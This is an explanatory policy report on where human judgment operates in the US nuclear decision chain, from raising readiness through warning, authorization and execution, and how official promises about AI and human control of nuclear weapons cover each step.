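# Where Human Judgment Operates in a Decision to Use Nuclear Weapons

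## The steps of a nuclear use decision and the people who take them

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on many smaller decisions by officers, officials and a national leader. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. But before the president decides, other people set the readiness of the forces, judge whether a sensor reading shows a missile and whether that missile is part of an attack, and choose which responses to present to the president. Others then check the order, carry it out and assess the results. The decision chain is this whole sequence, from raising readiness to assessing the results of a strike. An upstream judgment is any judgment made in the chain before the leader decides whether to order a strike.

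Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state warns and directs its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American version has about 250 separate ground, air and space systems. The steps below follow the American version because it is the best documented.

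### The eight steps

The first step comes before anyone has fired, when commanders decide how much of the force to make ready and how much to move out of harm's way. In 1980 the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could order bomber crews to start their engines on a warning alone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, defended that authority because aircraft have very few minutes to escape. A president can wait longer to answer an attack if bombers have already left their bases and submarines are at sea.

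In the next step, detection, infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor. Operators at ground stations and radar sites must decide whether the reading is a missile, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures. The operators pass on the data and sometimes their opinion of it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer describes how the operator of a coastal warning radar reported how confident he or she was in the reading.

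Attack assessment is mainly the job of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command. Its officers judge whether a warning is real, whether the launch threatens North America, how large the attack is and what it is aimed at. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, they look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), SAC's successor, now runs its own warning team alongside NORAD's. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), both teams must report no, medium or high confidence that a missile threatens North America. Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer before he became an analyst of command systems.

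Conferencing is the step in which someone decides who should hear the confidence level. In the first minutes, that decision falls to the senior officer on duty at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon post that convenes warning calls and transmits orders. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, that officers bring in advisers first, then increasingly senior people, and the president last if the matter warrants it. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of this and call the president at once. The step ends with the president on a secure line with whichever advisers have managed to join.

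The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president on the options and their likely consequences, and makes a recommendation. Most of the thinking behind the options was done years earlier. A president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers review the result. In a crisis, the narrower question is which of these prepared plans fits what is happening. STRATCOM can build a new plan on request, but Knight-Boyle reports that there is only time to plan small strikes.

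In the authorization step, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons or wait and, if using them, which option to order. Any order goes out with a code that proves who gave it.

To carry out the order, officers at the National Military Command Center turn it into an emergency action message, the coded and authenticated form in which it reaches the forces. Missile, submarine and bomber crews check that the order is authentic by comparing the message's codes with codes in their own safes. They cannot judge whether the order is lawful or wise, as Knight-Boyle points out, because a crew in an underground capsule has almost no idea why it was given. The senior officers at the command centers are the last people who can judge that.

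After the first detonations, somebody must work out what each side has lost and what the enemy can still fire. The United States has sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The people who read them may be working from aircraft by then. Hart and Goldwater expected an attack to leave the country dependent mostly on command posts that had taken off in time. The assessment goes to whoever holds presidential authority, who then considers the options again.

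The steps would be less orderly in practice than they look here. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, groups the same activities into three phases: assessing the situation, developing courses of action, and directing the force. It argues that leaders would move back and forth between the first two phases as their understanding changed, and that an order to strike is only one possible outcome and shouldn't be presumed. Separating the eight steps is still useful because different people answer a different question at each.

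### The clock

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Blair worked out how an American response would have to fit into that time.

| Minutes after launch | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning teams | Satellites detect the rocket plumes and send data to the command posts |
| 4 | NORAD and STRATCOM teams | They report their confidence that the threat is real |
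| 4–9 | Command posts | At medium or high confidence they notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM commander | Briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Warning teams | Radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | President | Deliberates, with or without advisers |
| 17–20 | President, then the Pentagon command center | The president gives the order; officers authenticate, format and transmit it |
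| 20–27 | Land-based missile crews | They check the message, unlock the missiles and fire |
| 27–30 | | The first Russian warheads detonate |
| 35–40 | Submarine crews | They begin to fire |

The president gets a briefing of about one minute and has seven minutes to decide. Other estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the window at under ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan put it at six in his memoirs. The physical launch explains little of why the window is so short. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give two minutes for launching a land-based missile and twelve for a submarine's, which would leave a leader 28 or 18 minutes out of 30. Detection, assessment, conferencing, transmission and the staggered firing of the missiles use up most of the rest.

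In Blair's timetable, the briefing begins at minute nine, but the radars make their first detections between minutes ten and fifteen. The radar confirmation that dual phenomenology calls for may therefore arrive when the president is already deliberating, and a president in a hurry could give the order before it does.

A missile from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran 2019) gives flight times from eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. On Blair's timeline, a warhead that took 15 minutes would land while the president was deliberating, and one that took eight would land before the briefing. Such a strike might also destroy the sensors and command posts that the later steps depend on.

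This timetable is one analyst's reconstruction of one scenario, a Russian attack large enough to threaten the American missile force. In a regional war in which an enemy has used a few weapons, Chambers and colleagues expect the pressure to unfold over hours or days. Even in the timetable, American submarines fire after the first Russian warheads have landed, which they can do because a submarine on patrol is very hard to find. The deadline applies only to the missiles in silos, which cannot move, and to the president's own ability to send an order.

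### What counts as judgment

People are present at every step, but they do not necessarily exercise judgment at each one. Here, a person exercises judgment if they could have reached a different conclusion from the same information and their conclusion changes what happens next.

When a missile crew compares the codes in a message with the codes in its safe, the result matters enormously, but this is a checklist step because two competent officers looking at the same codes will agree on whether they match. A cabinet member listening to the emergency conference may privately think the warning is false, a conclusion that others might not share. But in Blair's account, advisers on the call only listen unless the president asks for their views, so if nobody asks, this adviser's conclusion has no effect on the outcome. A NORAD officer choosing between medium and high confidence and a duty officer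 deciding whether to wake the president are both exercising judgment that can affect the outcome and on which competent people could disagree.

A change in the rules can add judgment to a step or remove it. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and their tankers on any indication of a missile attack. After false data twice sent crews to their aircraft that month, the instructions changed. Under most conditions, he now had to weigh data received directly from the sensors against data from NORAD. Hart and Goldwater saw the value of checklists to people under extreme pressure, but they doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario, and they asked whether the controllers' training left enough room for "sound judgment".

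Their overall verdict was reassuring: at every step, they wrote, trained personnel "evaluate and make judgments on the meaning of the data". The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, held that the system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". These statements conflict less than they seem to. A warning officer can check the display by telephoning a radar site, but a president with seven minutes and a summary has very little to check it against, and may be free to disagree without having any grounds to.

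### Launching on warning or waiting out the attack

The deadline in Blair's timetable exists because the United States keeps the option to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Some officials call this "launch under attack," and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive.

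Riding out an attack means waiting for warheads to land before responding, so leaders know whether the attack is real without having to decide how far to trust a satellite. If it is real, the country will probably lose many of its land-based missiles, and perhaps its leader or the communication links to its forces. Launching on warning saves the missiles, but a mistaken attack assessment cannot be corrected after launch because ballistic missiles cannot be recalled. An early National Security Council study contrasted them with bombers, which can turn back, and described it as essential to avoid firing missiles on a false warning.

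Supporters of the option defend it as a deterrent. Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that it would make an attack on the American missile fields risky and unattractive. Chambers and colleagues similarly argue today that an enemy who cannot count on catching the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and that the retaliatory missiles would in any case strike silos the Soviets had already emptied. He advised cancelling the option, but the government kept it.

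Official policy since then has been to have the capability without relying on it. A Reagan directive put it in those terms and added that Soviet planners should be left uncertain about what the United States would do. Experts disagree about how much pressure this puts on a president. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think the whole policy is built to push the president toward launching. The president can always decline, as Chambers and colleagues say, but to keep the option available, the officers who handle a warning before it reaches the president must work fast enough to allow a launch in time. They must do this during every serious warning, including false alarms and those in which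 no president would have launched.

### Always and never

Any nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The Defense Department assigns both jobs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which must ensure authorized use and prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Analysts call this the always/never problem, since measures that serve one requirement can work against the other.

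Some improvements avoid the conflict, such as warhead designs that, according to Chambers and colleagues, both reduce accidents and make the weapon more effective. Many others involve a trade-off. A satellite system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also produce false alarms, and Hart and Goldwater described setting the detection threshold as a continuing problem. At the launch stage, a squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews. One crew cannot fire the missiles alone, but if two crews turn their keys, the missiles fire even if the other three refuse.

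### Five routes to nuclear use

The chain can end in nuclear use by several routes, and a safeguard on one may do nothing for another.

When a response is based on a false warning, the mistake is made during detection or assessment, and everyone afterwards may act sensibly on bad information. Chambers and colleagues report that people caught all past false missile warnings before any reached a presidential decision on use. A response to a real attack involves the same posts, but the danger is that someone will disbelieve a true warning or run out of time.

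Deliberate first use, which the United States has never renounced, does not depend on detecting an attack. The process starts with the president or with a war that is going badly, and usually no incoming missile sets the deadline. Kehler said that in such a case he would look for an "entering argument", a reason why anyone was discussing nuclear weapons. Human judgment then matters most in the choice of options and the authorization.

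Unauthorized or mistaken execution, whether by a rogue crew or through an honest error in relaying messages, bypasses the president's decision. Blair wrote that he personally knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gave no date and did not say how it ended, so the incident shows that the error can occur but reveals little about how close it came to causing a launch.

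In the last step, the leader or a successor must decide whether to order follow-on strikes, relying on damaged sensors and uncertain reports of what the first strikes did.

### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all of this account comes from partial sources. Hart and Goldwater prepared classified and published versions of their report, and the 2019 study for Congress has a classified annex. The presidential guidance that shapes the strike options is secret, though the Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified description. Much of what outsiders know about the conferences comes from retired officers, whose accounts do not always agree. Blair thought the first word might reach a president through a direct cell phone call, but Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, described a formal procedure that runs through the White House Military Office.

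Less is documented about Russia. The National Security Archive considers Soviet nuclear strategy largely undocumented and has no definitive information on the role of launch on warning in it. However, it takes Vladimir Putin's public remarks in October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia now has a launch-on-warning posture.

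## How to tell which steps are automated, and which ones official promises cover

American nuclear command relies heavily on machines at some steps and almost entirely on people at others, so the question of whether the whole system is automated has no useful answer. An official promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could likewise apply to all eight steps or only to the president's decision, and governments seldom say which.

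### Four functions and ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work shared by people and machines into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A satellite acquires information when it senses the heat of a rocket motor. Analysis is working out that the heat comes from a missile heading for North America. Selecting a decision means choosing a strike option, and acting on it means firing the missiles.

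Designers can automate each function to a different degree, which the model describes on a ten-level scale. At level 1, a person does everything. The computer lists every option at level 2, narrows the list to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation only if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards, it acts without asking, and people learn less and less about what it has done, until at level 10 it operates without regard to human input.

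The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when interpreting official promises. If the responsible officer is confused or out of contact, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system acts. Engineers often call level 5 "human in the loop" and level 6 "human on the loop", but governments have not settled what they mean by either phrase, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

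### Rating the eight steps

The ratings below are rough estimates for the American system, based on public accounts of how each step works. Another analyst could reasonably move several of them by a level or two. The scale fits choosing and acting better than it fits sensing. For the information functions, a high rating means that machines collect or interpret data without waiting for a person.

| Step | Main function | Approximate level | Reason |
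|---|---|---|---|
| Raising readiness | Selecting and acting | 1–2 | Warning data arrive automatically, but commanders decide whether to alert the forces |
| Detection | Acquiring information | 7 | Satellites watch for heat and send readings without waiting for a request |
| Attack assessment | Analysing information | 4 | Computers turn the readings into a picture of an attack; officers decide how far to believe it |
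| Conferencing | Selecting | 1–2 | A duty officer decides whom to call; the machines connect the calls |
| Preparing options | Selecting | 2–3 | Computers help planners match weapons to targets; people choose which plans to present |
| Authorization | Selecting | 1 | The president chooses, and no public account describes a machine recommending a choice |
| Execution | Acting | 5 before launch, 10 after | The equipment fires only once crews have turned their keys, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile |
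| Assessing results | Acquiring and analysing | 7 for sensing, 2–3 for analysis | Sensors detect nuclear explosions unaided; people work out what each side has left |

Detection and authorization belong to the same command system but are six levels apart, and they involve very different work. Detection requires watching vast areas continuously and reporting a launch within about a minute, which people could not do by eye. If a sensor is wrong, officers still have a few minutes to catch the error. Authorization is a single decision that a president may never have to make, and nobody can reverse it once the missiles have launched.

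In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview about nuclear command, two former American officials gave further reasons for leaving that choice to a person. Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the National Security Council, argued that using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision" and that a president has to weigh much more than the expected damage. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, said that keeping the president in charge means some very stressful minutes, but that removing human decision-making would add substantial risk for very little gain.

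Even when authorization is rated 1, the president depends on machines, which helped produce both the warning and the options. The model rates each function separately, so the authorization rating can show that a person makes the final choice, but not how much machines contributed to it.

The ratings also describe how the work is supposed to be done, and people may do it differently. An officer who accepts every picture of an attack that the computer produces works at level 4 on paper, but no longer contributes anything. Parasuraman and Riley called this kind of overreliance "misuse" of automation, and linked it to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Su and colleagues warn that operators using AI in nuclear command may gradually mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgment. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

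### Does more automation make people worse at catching errors?

Parasuraman and his co-authors argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who used to work out where a missile was heading now checks a computer's answer. Checking is a different skill, and it may fade if the computer is nearly always right.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation and found that as machines took over more of the analysis and decision-making, people's routine performance improved, but they recovered less well when the machine failed. That could be a bad trade-off for missile warning. With a computer's help, a warning team might handle hundreds of harmless test launches faster and more accurately, but do worse the one time the computer reports an attack that isn't happening.

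The finding may not apply to warning teams, though. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that most of the 18 experiments took place in laboratories and that only four used anyone other than students. In those four, the pattern mostly disappeared. With more automation, commercial pilots did better at routine work, military personnel planning drone routes, a task outside their specialty, did worse, and neither air traffic controllers nor a group of active-duty military personnel showed a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to how well the operators performed, but it improved their awareness of what was going on.

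This is a serious weakness in the evidence, but the danger may still be real. Of these five studies, only the one with air traffic controllers tested how people coped when they had to take back control. It found no effect, but one null result from air traffic control isn't enough to predict how a missile warning team would react to a false warning of an attack. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that the original finding may hold for simple tasks. There are too few studies of experts doing complex work to predict much in either direction.

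They also object to the scale itself. In a complex plant, they argue, so many automatic devices work in combination that assigning a level to the whole arrangement is largely guesswork. Several airlines reached a similar conclusion after training pilots to think in fixed levels of automation. The airlines dropped the levels after finding that pilots combined the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that didn't fit a single scale. American nuclear command also combines many systems, so the same criticism applies to the table above. The table is useful for describing who does what at each step, but not for predicting how often a step will fail.

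### The promise that covers the most steps

The broadest American promise is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear policy. The Department commits in all cases to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" makes the promise cover detection, attack assessment, conferencing and the preparation of options, since all four inform the president. "Executing" adds the officers who transmit the order and the crews who carry it out. "Terminate" extends the promise to the end of a nuclear war, and so to at least some of the work of judging what the first strikes achieved.

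The word "critical" narrows the promise, and the Department does not define it. Officials could decide that a program that discards doubtful satellite readings is not critical, because officers review the readings that remain. But if the program discarded readings of a real launch, or marked a false launch as certain, it would affect what the president was told afterwards.

The wording does not cover some actions. In 1980, for example, SAC's commander could order bombers to start their engines on a warning alone. Such an order raises readiness, but it neither informs nor executes a presidential decision. The sentence also refers only to the president, so read literally, it does not cover an officer acting under predelegation, meaning authority given in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

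The promise also allows a great deal of AI. A person is in the loop at level 5 even if a computer has done all the analysis and the person has 30 seconds to approve the result. McGuire suggested a statement on AI and nuclear decisions while he was at the White House in 2021. His concern was the decision to use the weapons, and he has never wanted to keep AI out of the command system. He said AI has to be "throughout" it, and he expects large benefits for early warning. By his account, Pentagon officials found the idea of a statement odd, and the sentence got into the review partly because they had more pressing things to argue about.

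McGuire thinks that once a nuclear war has begun, AI might make some decisions about further use, though not the decision about initial use. But the review promises a human "in all cases" and mentions ending nuclear use as well as starting it. If officials who helped bring about the promise expect it to lapse after the first detonation, its wording is a poor guide to what would happen during a war.

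In July 2022, three months before the Pentagon published its review, France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also referred to actions critical to "informing and executing", but applied the phrase to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". That wording covers decisions by a British prime minister or a French president, and it clearly includes follow-on strikes. Su and colleagues found that states have still not worked out which actions are critical.

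### The promise about the decision itself

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording covers only authorization. A state could let software detect a launch, assess it and recommend a response without a person checking the work, and still keep the promise as long as a leader made the final choice. The wording doesn't cover execution either, because by then a human has already decided.

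Vaddi said the statement was much simpler and less expansive than the American one, and he would not call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he considered a success because China rarely commits to anything on nuclear policy. Neither account included a way to verify compliance.

Still, Biden and Xi directly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the 2022 review leaves implicit. The review's promise to keep a human involved covers the actions that inform and execute the president's decisions, but not the decisions themselves.

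In 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department's position had not changed and that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons. This wording comes from Vaddi's summary, so little can be inferred from the exact words. Like the Biden–Xi statement, it requires a human in the decision and doesn't mention the steps that inform it. But if the position has not changed, the broader 2022 promise should still stand.

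### What Congress has written

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual U.S. defense act for fiscal 2025, covers AI and nuclear weapons in two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. It favours using AI to strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications and to make planning more efficient, as long as this does not put the weapons at greater risk. Congress therefore encouraged AI at several of the steps where the 2022 review requires a human in the loop.

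The other part states the American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three ways it might do so: by interfering with how the weapons function, by interfering with the checks that show an order really comes from the command authorities, or by weakening "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

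"Positive human actions" is more exact than "human in the loop" because it requires a person to do something, such as turn a key. Failing to object is not enough. On the ten-level scale, this permits level 5 and rules out level 6. But Congress applied the phrase only to the execution of the president's decisions, so it doesn't cover the steps that inform those decisions. Congress also used "should not", which is weaker than "shall not".

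Congress's requirement covers carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while Biden and Xi's statement covers making that decision. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) nevertheless presented the requirement as something Biden and Xi had also agreed to. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes it as keeping "final authorization" under human control. That is a fair account of the aim, although the section, like the 2022 review, only assumes that the president makes the decision and does not require it.

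Vaddi thinks section 1638 goes beyond all the other commitments, because it suggests that every commander who helps carry out a nuclear order must take a deliberate action. In his example of where this could matter, a president approves an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, and weapons already in the region then search for mobile missile launchers and strike them without further instructions. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way. The Biden–Xi statement would allow them, since a human made the original decision. Under section 1638, lawyers could argue over whether one human order at the start was enough or whether each strike needed its own. Vaddi is probably right that Congress went further on execution, but it asked for less than the Pentagon had already promised on every step before the president's decision.

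Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. A 2023 bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes a bill that would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. She told reporters she expected her limits to go into the fiscal 2027 defense act, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

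The Senate Armed Services Committee then approved a text that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because it would keep AI out of the decision altogether. But it is still unclear where a decision begins. If a program ranks the strike options and the president takes the top one, a defender of the program could say it only gave advice.

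The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on June 2, 2026. Her ban would have covered the preparation of options. A committee's text is not legally binding until Congress enacts it.

The table below compares the four wordings step by step. "Assumed" means the wording presupposes human control of the step without requiring it.

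| Step | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Section 1638 | Senate committee text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising readiness | No | No | No | No |
| Detection | Yes, if "critical" | No | No; favours AI | No |
| Attack assessment | Yes, if "critical" | No | No | No |
| Conferencing | Yes, if "critical" | No | No | No |
| Preparing options | Yes, if "critical" | No | No; favours AI in planning | No |
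| Authorization | Assumed | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Execution | Yes, if "critical" | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Assessing results | Partly | No | No | No |

Some of these entries depend on interpretation. For example, a decision to strike again would count as a new authorization under the Biden–Xi wording, but the damage assessment behind it would not. Still, no reasonable reading of the three later texts requires a human to check a missile warning. Only the 2022 review requires that, and it is a policy document that a later administration can replace.

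### The other nuclear-armed states

The remaining governments have promised less, and several have promised nothing. Britain and France are politically bound by their joint paper with the United States. Those three countries and Pakistan also endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI that calls for "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decision-making. "Involvement" could cover the steps before a leader's decision, but it requires less than control. Apart from this endorsement, Pakistan's government has mostly discussed military AI without mentioning nuclear weapons.

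China's commitment is the sentence from Lima. Extending it to more steps would be difficult, partly because China and the United States use the same terms differently. Su and colleagues report that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software and applications used in technical command systems. The American definition also includes planning, decision-making and directing forces. If both governments promised human control over nuclear command, their promises could therefore cover different steps.

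Russia has taken no clear official position. The closest is a December 2024 interview with Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based missile forces. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because Russia had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine tasks. Western studies have found broad support among Russian experts for keeping people at the centre of nuclear decisions. But Karakaev based his view on the current state of the technology, so his statement doesn't rule out replacing humans once the technology improves.

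India, Israel and North Korea haven't set out a position either. Retired Indian officers have urged their government to rule out autonomous launch. India has published its command structure, in which only a political council can authorize nuclear use and an executive council gives it the information for its decisions. India could therefore name the body that a promise applied to. Israel does not openly discuss its nuclear forces, so it is unlikely to make a public promise about controlling them.

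Some states without nuclear weapons have also resisted. In 2023, while seeking support for a declaration on the military use of AI, the United States dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons after some of these governments objected. Their officials worried privately that such a sentence would make it seem legitimate for a human to order a nuclear strike. Other critics think the promises offer only an illusion of safety unless governments add verifiable standards. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss human control of each function separately. These states could then, for example, require an officer to compare every attack assessment with the original sensor data before it reaches a leader.

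## Raising readiness before any attack is detected

Raising readiness is the first step in the decision chain, and none of the official promises of human control clearly covers it. Commanders do it in response to a crisis or signs that an enemy may be preparing an attack, and they usually have hours or days to think. But the enemy can see much of what they do, so it may raise its own readiness too.

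### What an alert order changes

The American military grades readiness in five defense conditions, or DEFCONs, from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 at maximum readiness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff introduced them on November 1, 1959. Until then each command had its own scale, which could have caused great confusion in an emergency, according to an official NORAD history.

Each command keeps a list of actions for each DEFCON level. The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) describes a checklist that one SAC wing used in 1964.

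| DEFCON | General meaning | What SAC did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Normal peacetime readiness | Nothing extra |
| 4 | Closer intelligence watch and tighter security | SAC's everyday level for many years |
| 3 | Above normal | Staffs prepared to disperse aircraft, crews put idle missiles on alert, and an airborne command post took off |
| 2 | Just below maximum | Everyone returned from leave, most flying stopped, and officers gave crews their routes and targets |
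| 1 | Maximum | Bomber crews started their engines, shut them down and waited on board; missile crews stayed at their consoles |

Officers call raising the readiness of forces "force generation." For B-47 bombers, it included spreading them over more airfields so that a surprise attack would catch fewer of them. A navy can also send submarines to sea, because they are easy targets in port.

Analysts believe that India and Pakistan store most of their warheads apart from their missiles, and that China has long done the same with much of its force. To raise readiness, these states would also have to attach the warheads to the missiles, which specialists call mating. A missile without a warhead can't cause a nuclear explosion if it is fired by mistake, so mating removes a safeguard that American silo missiles don't have even in peacetime.

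### Who may order it, and what follows automatically

The order to raise readiness does not have to come from the president. In their emergency procedures, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) counted both the president and the defense secretary as national command authorities, and listed a conference on changing alert levels separately from the conferences on missile warnings. The DEFCON alert system was first used in May 1960, after a summit with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev collapsed over a downed American spy plane. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, report that Defense Secretary Thomas Gates raised the level from 4 to 3 as a "prudent" move.

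Commanders can also raise the readiness of their own units. Air & Space's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear "Incoming!"* counts at least a dozen local alerts since 1959, some of which commanders ordered themselves. The only known worldwide increases came in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001. Because NORAD's forces belong to two countries, a 1959 agreement required the American and Canadian chiefs of staff to consult their political leaders before raising NORAD's readiness in a politically sensitive period of tension.

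During the Berlin crisis of 1961, SAC lost contact with its missile warning radars and the air defense command at the same moment. General Thomas Power, who ran SAC, had no intelligence of Soviet preparations for a strike, but he used his own authority to send his alert bombers to the runways. Contact returned after about four minutes. According to a press report, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, SAC let the bombers keep moving to be safe, and half its fleet was waiting to take off 12½ minutes after Power's first order. Power could risk being wrong because the aircraft stayed on the ground.

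Some changes in readiness need no separate decision. Once officials declare an emergency because missiles are in the air, all other forces go to DEFCON 1 by definition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*. In 1964, SAC went to DEFCON 1 as soon as part of its alert force launched, even if the bombers had orders only to fly to a holding point. Under the rules of 1959, when NORAD's commander declared a certain level of air defense readiness, that decision also allowed American interceptors to carry nuclear weapons into Canadian airspace.

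### Why the choice is hard

Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, studied the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973. He argued that leaders who do nothing in a crisis leave their forces and command posts exposed and may look irresolute, but that ordering an alert may frighten the other side into doing the same. Sagan also found that political leaders poorly understood what their orders would set in motion. In 1960, for example, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates wanted a quiet increase in readiness, but the military's preparations quickly became public.

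An alert can protect a country by making more of its nuclear weapons ready to use. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) gives figures showing that the United States kept about 1,500 strategic nuclear weapons on alert in mid-1962, and estimates that it could have used 3,500 with every force made ready. A country that can more than double its usable weapons in a few days has less reason to fear a surprise attack. But an opponent cannot easily tell whether the extra weapons are there to survive a first strike or to carry one out. Allies can worry too. *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (National Security Archive, 2021) recounts that in 1959 Canadian officials feared SAC's nuclear-armed flights over their country might trigger a war.

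Raising readiness also increases the risk of accidents. The US Strategic Air Command kept B-52 bombers carrying nuclear bombs in the air around the clock, and stopped only after one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968.

Dispersing bombers and submarines gives a president more time to decide later, but it does not protect missiles in silos. An alert only makes more of those missiles ready to fire. Officers who have spent days expecting an attack may also be quicker to believe an ambiguous warning.

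### Cuba, October 1962

An American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962. Kennedy and his advisers had several days to decide what to do before he announced a naval blockade on October 22. Pentagon records suggest that officials were discussing on October 21 whether to go to DEFCON 2 or 3, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). Most American forces went to DEFCON 3, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) went on to DEFCON 2. Accounts differ on when SAC did so, with dates ranging from October 22 to 24.

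SAC soon had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 weapons ready, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* summarizes SAC's own history, the source of these figures. The build-up continued after Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba. SAC reached its peak of 2,962 weapons on November 4 and stayed at DEFCON 2 until November 21. American officials had some reason for this, because they suspected that Khrushchev's promise was a trick.

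U.S. officials had incomplete information. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not believe that Soviet warheads had reached Cuba, but a cargo ship had unloaded 90 of them there on October 4. To have more missiles ready, Strategic Air Command (SAC) added nine from test and training sites in California to the war plan.

Kennedy and his civilian officials tried to stop the military from provoking Moscow by accident. On October 23 Kennedy forbade the Navy to force Soviet submarines to the surface with depth charges, then allowed practice charges, which the Navy later dropped near the submarine B-59. A State Department official objected to a rocket launch planned for October 24 because the rocket would fly toward the Soviet Union. The Pentagon postponed the launch to October 27, which probably turned out to be the tensest day of the crisis.

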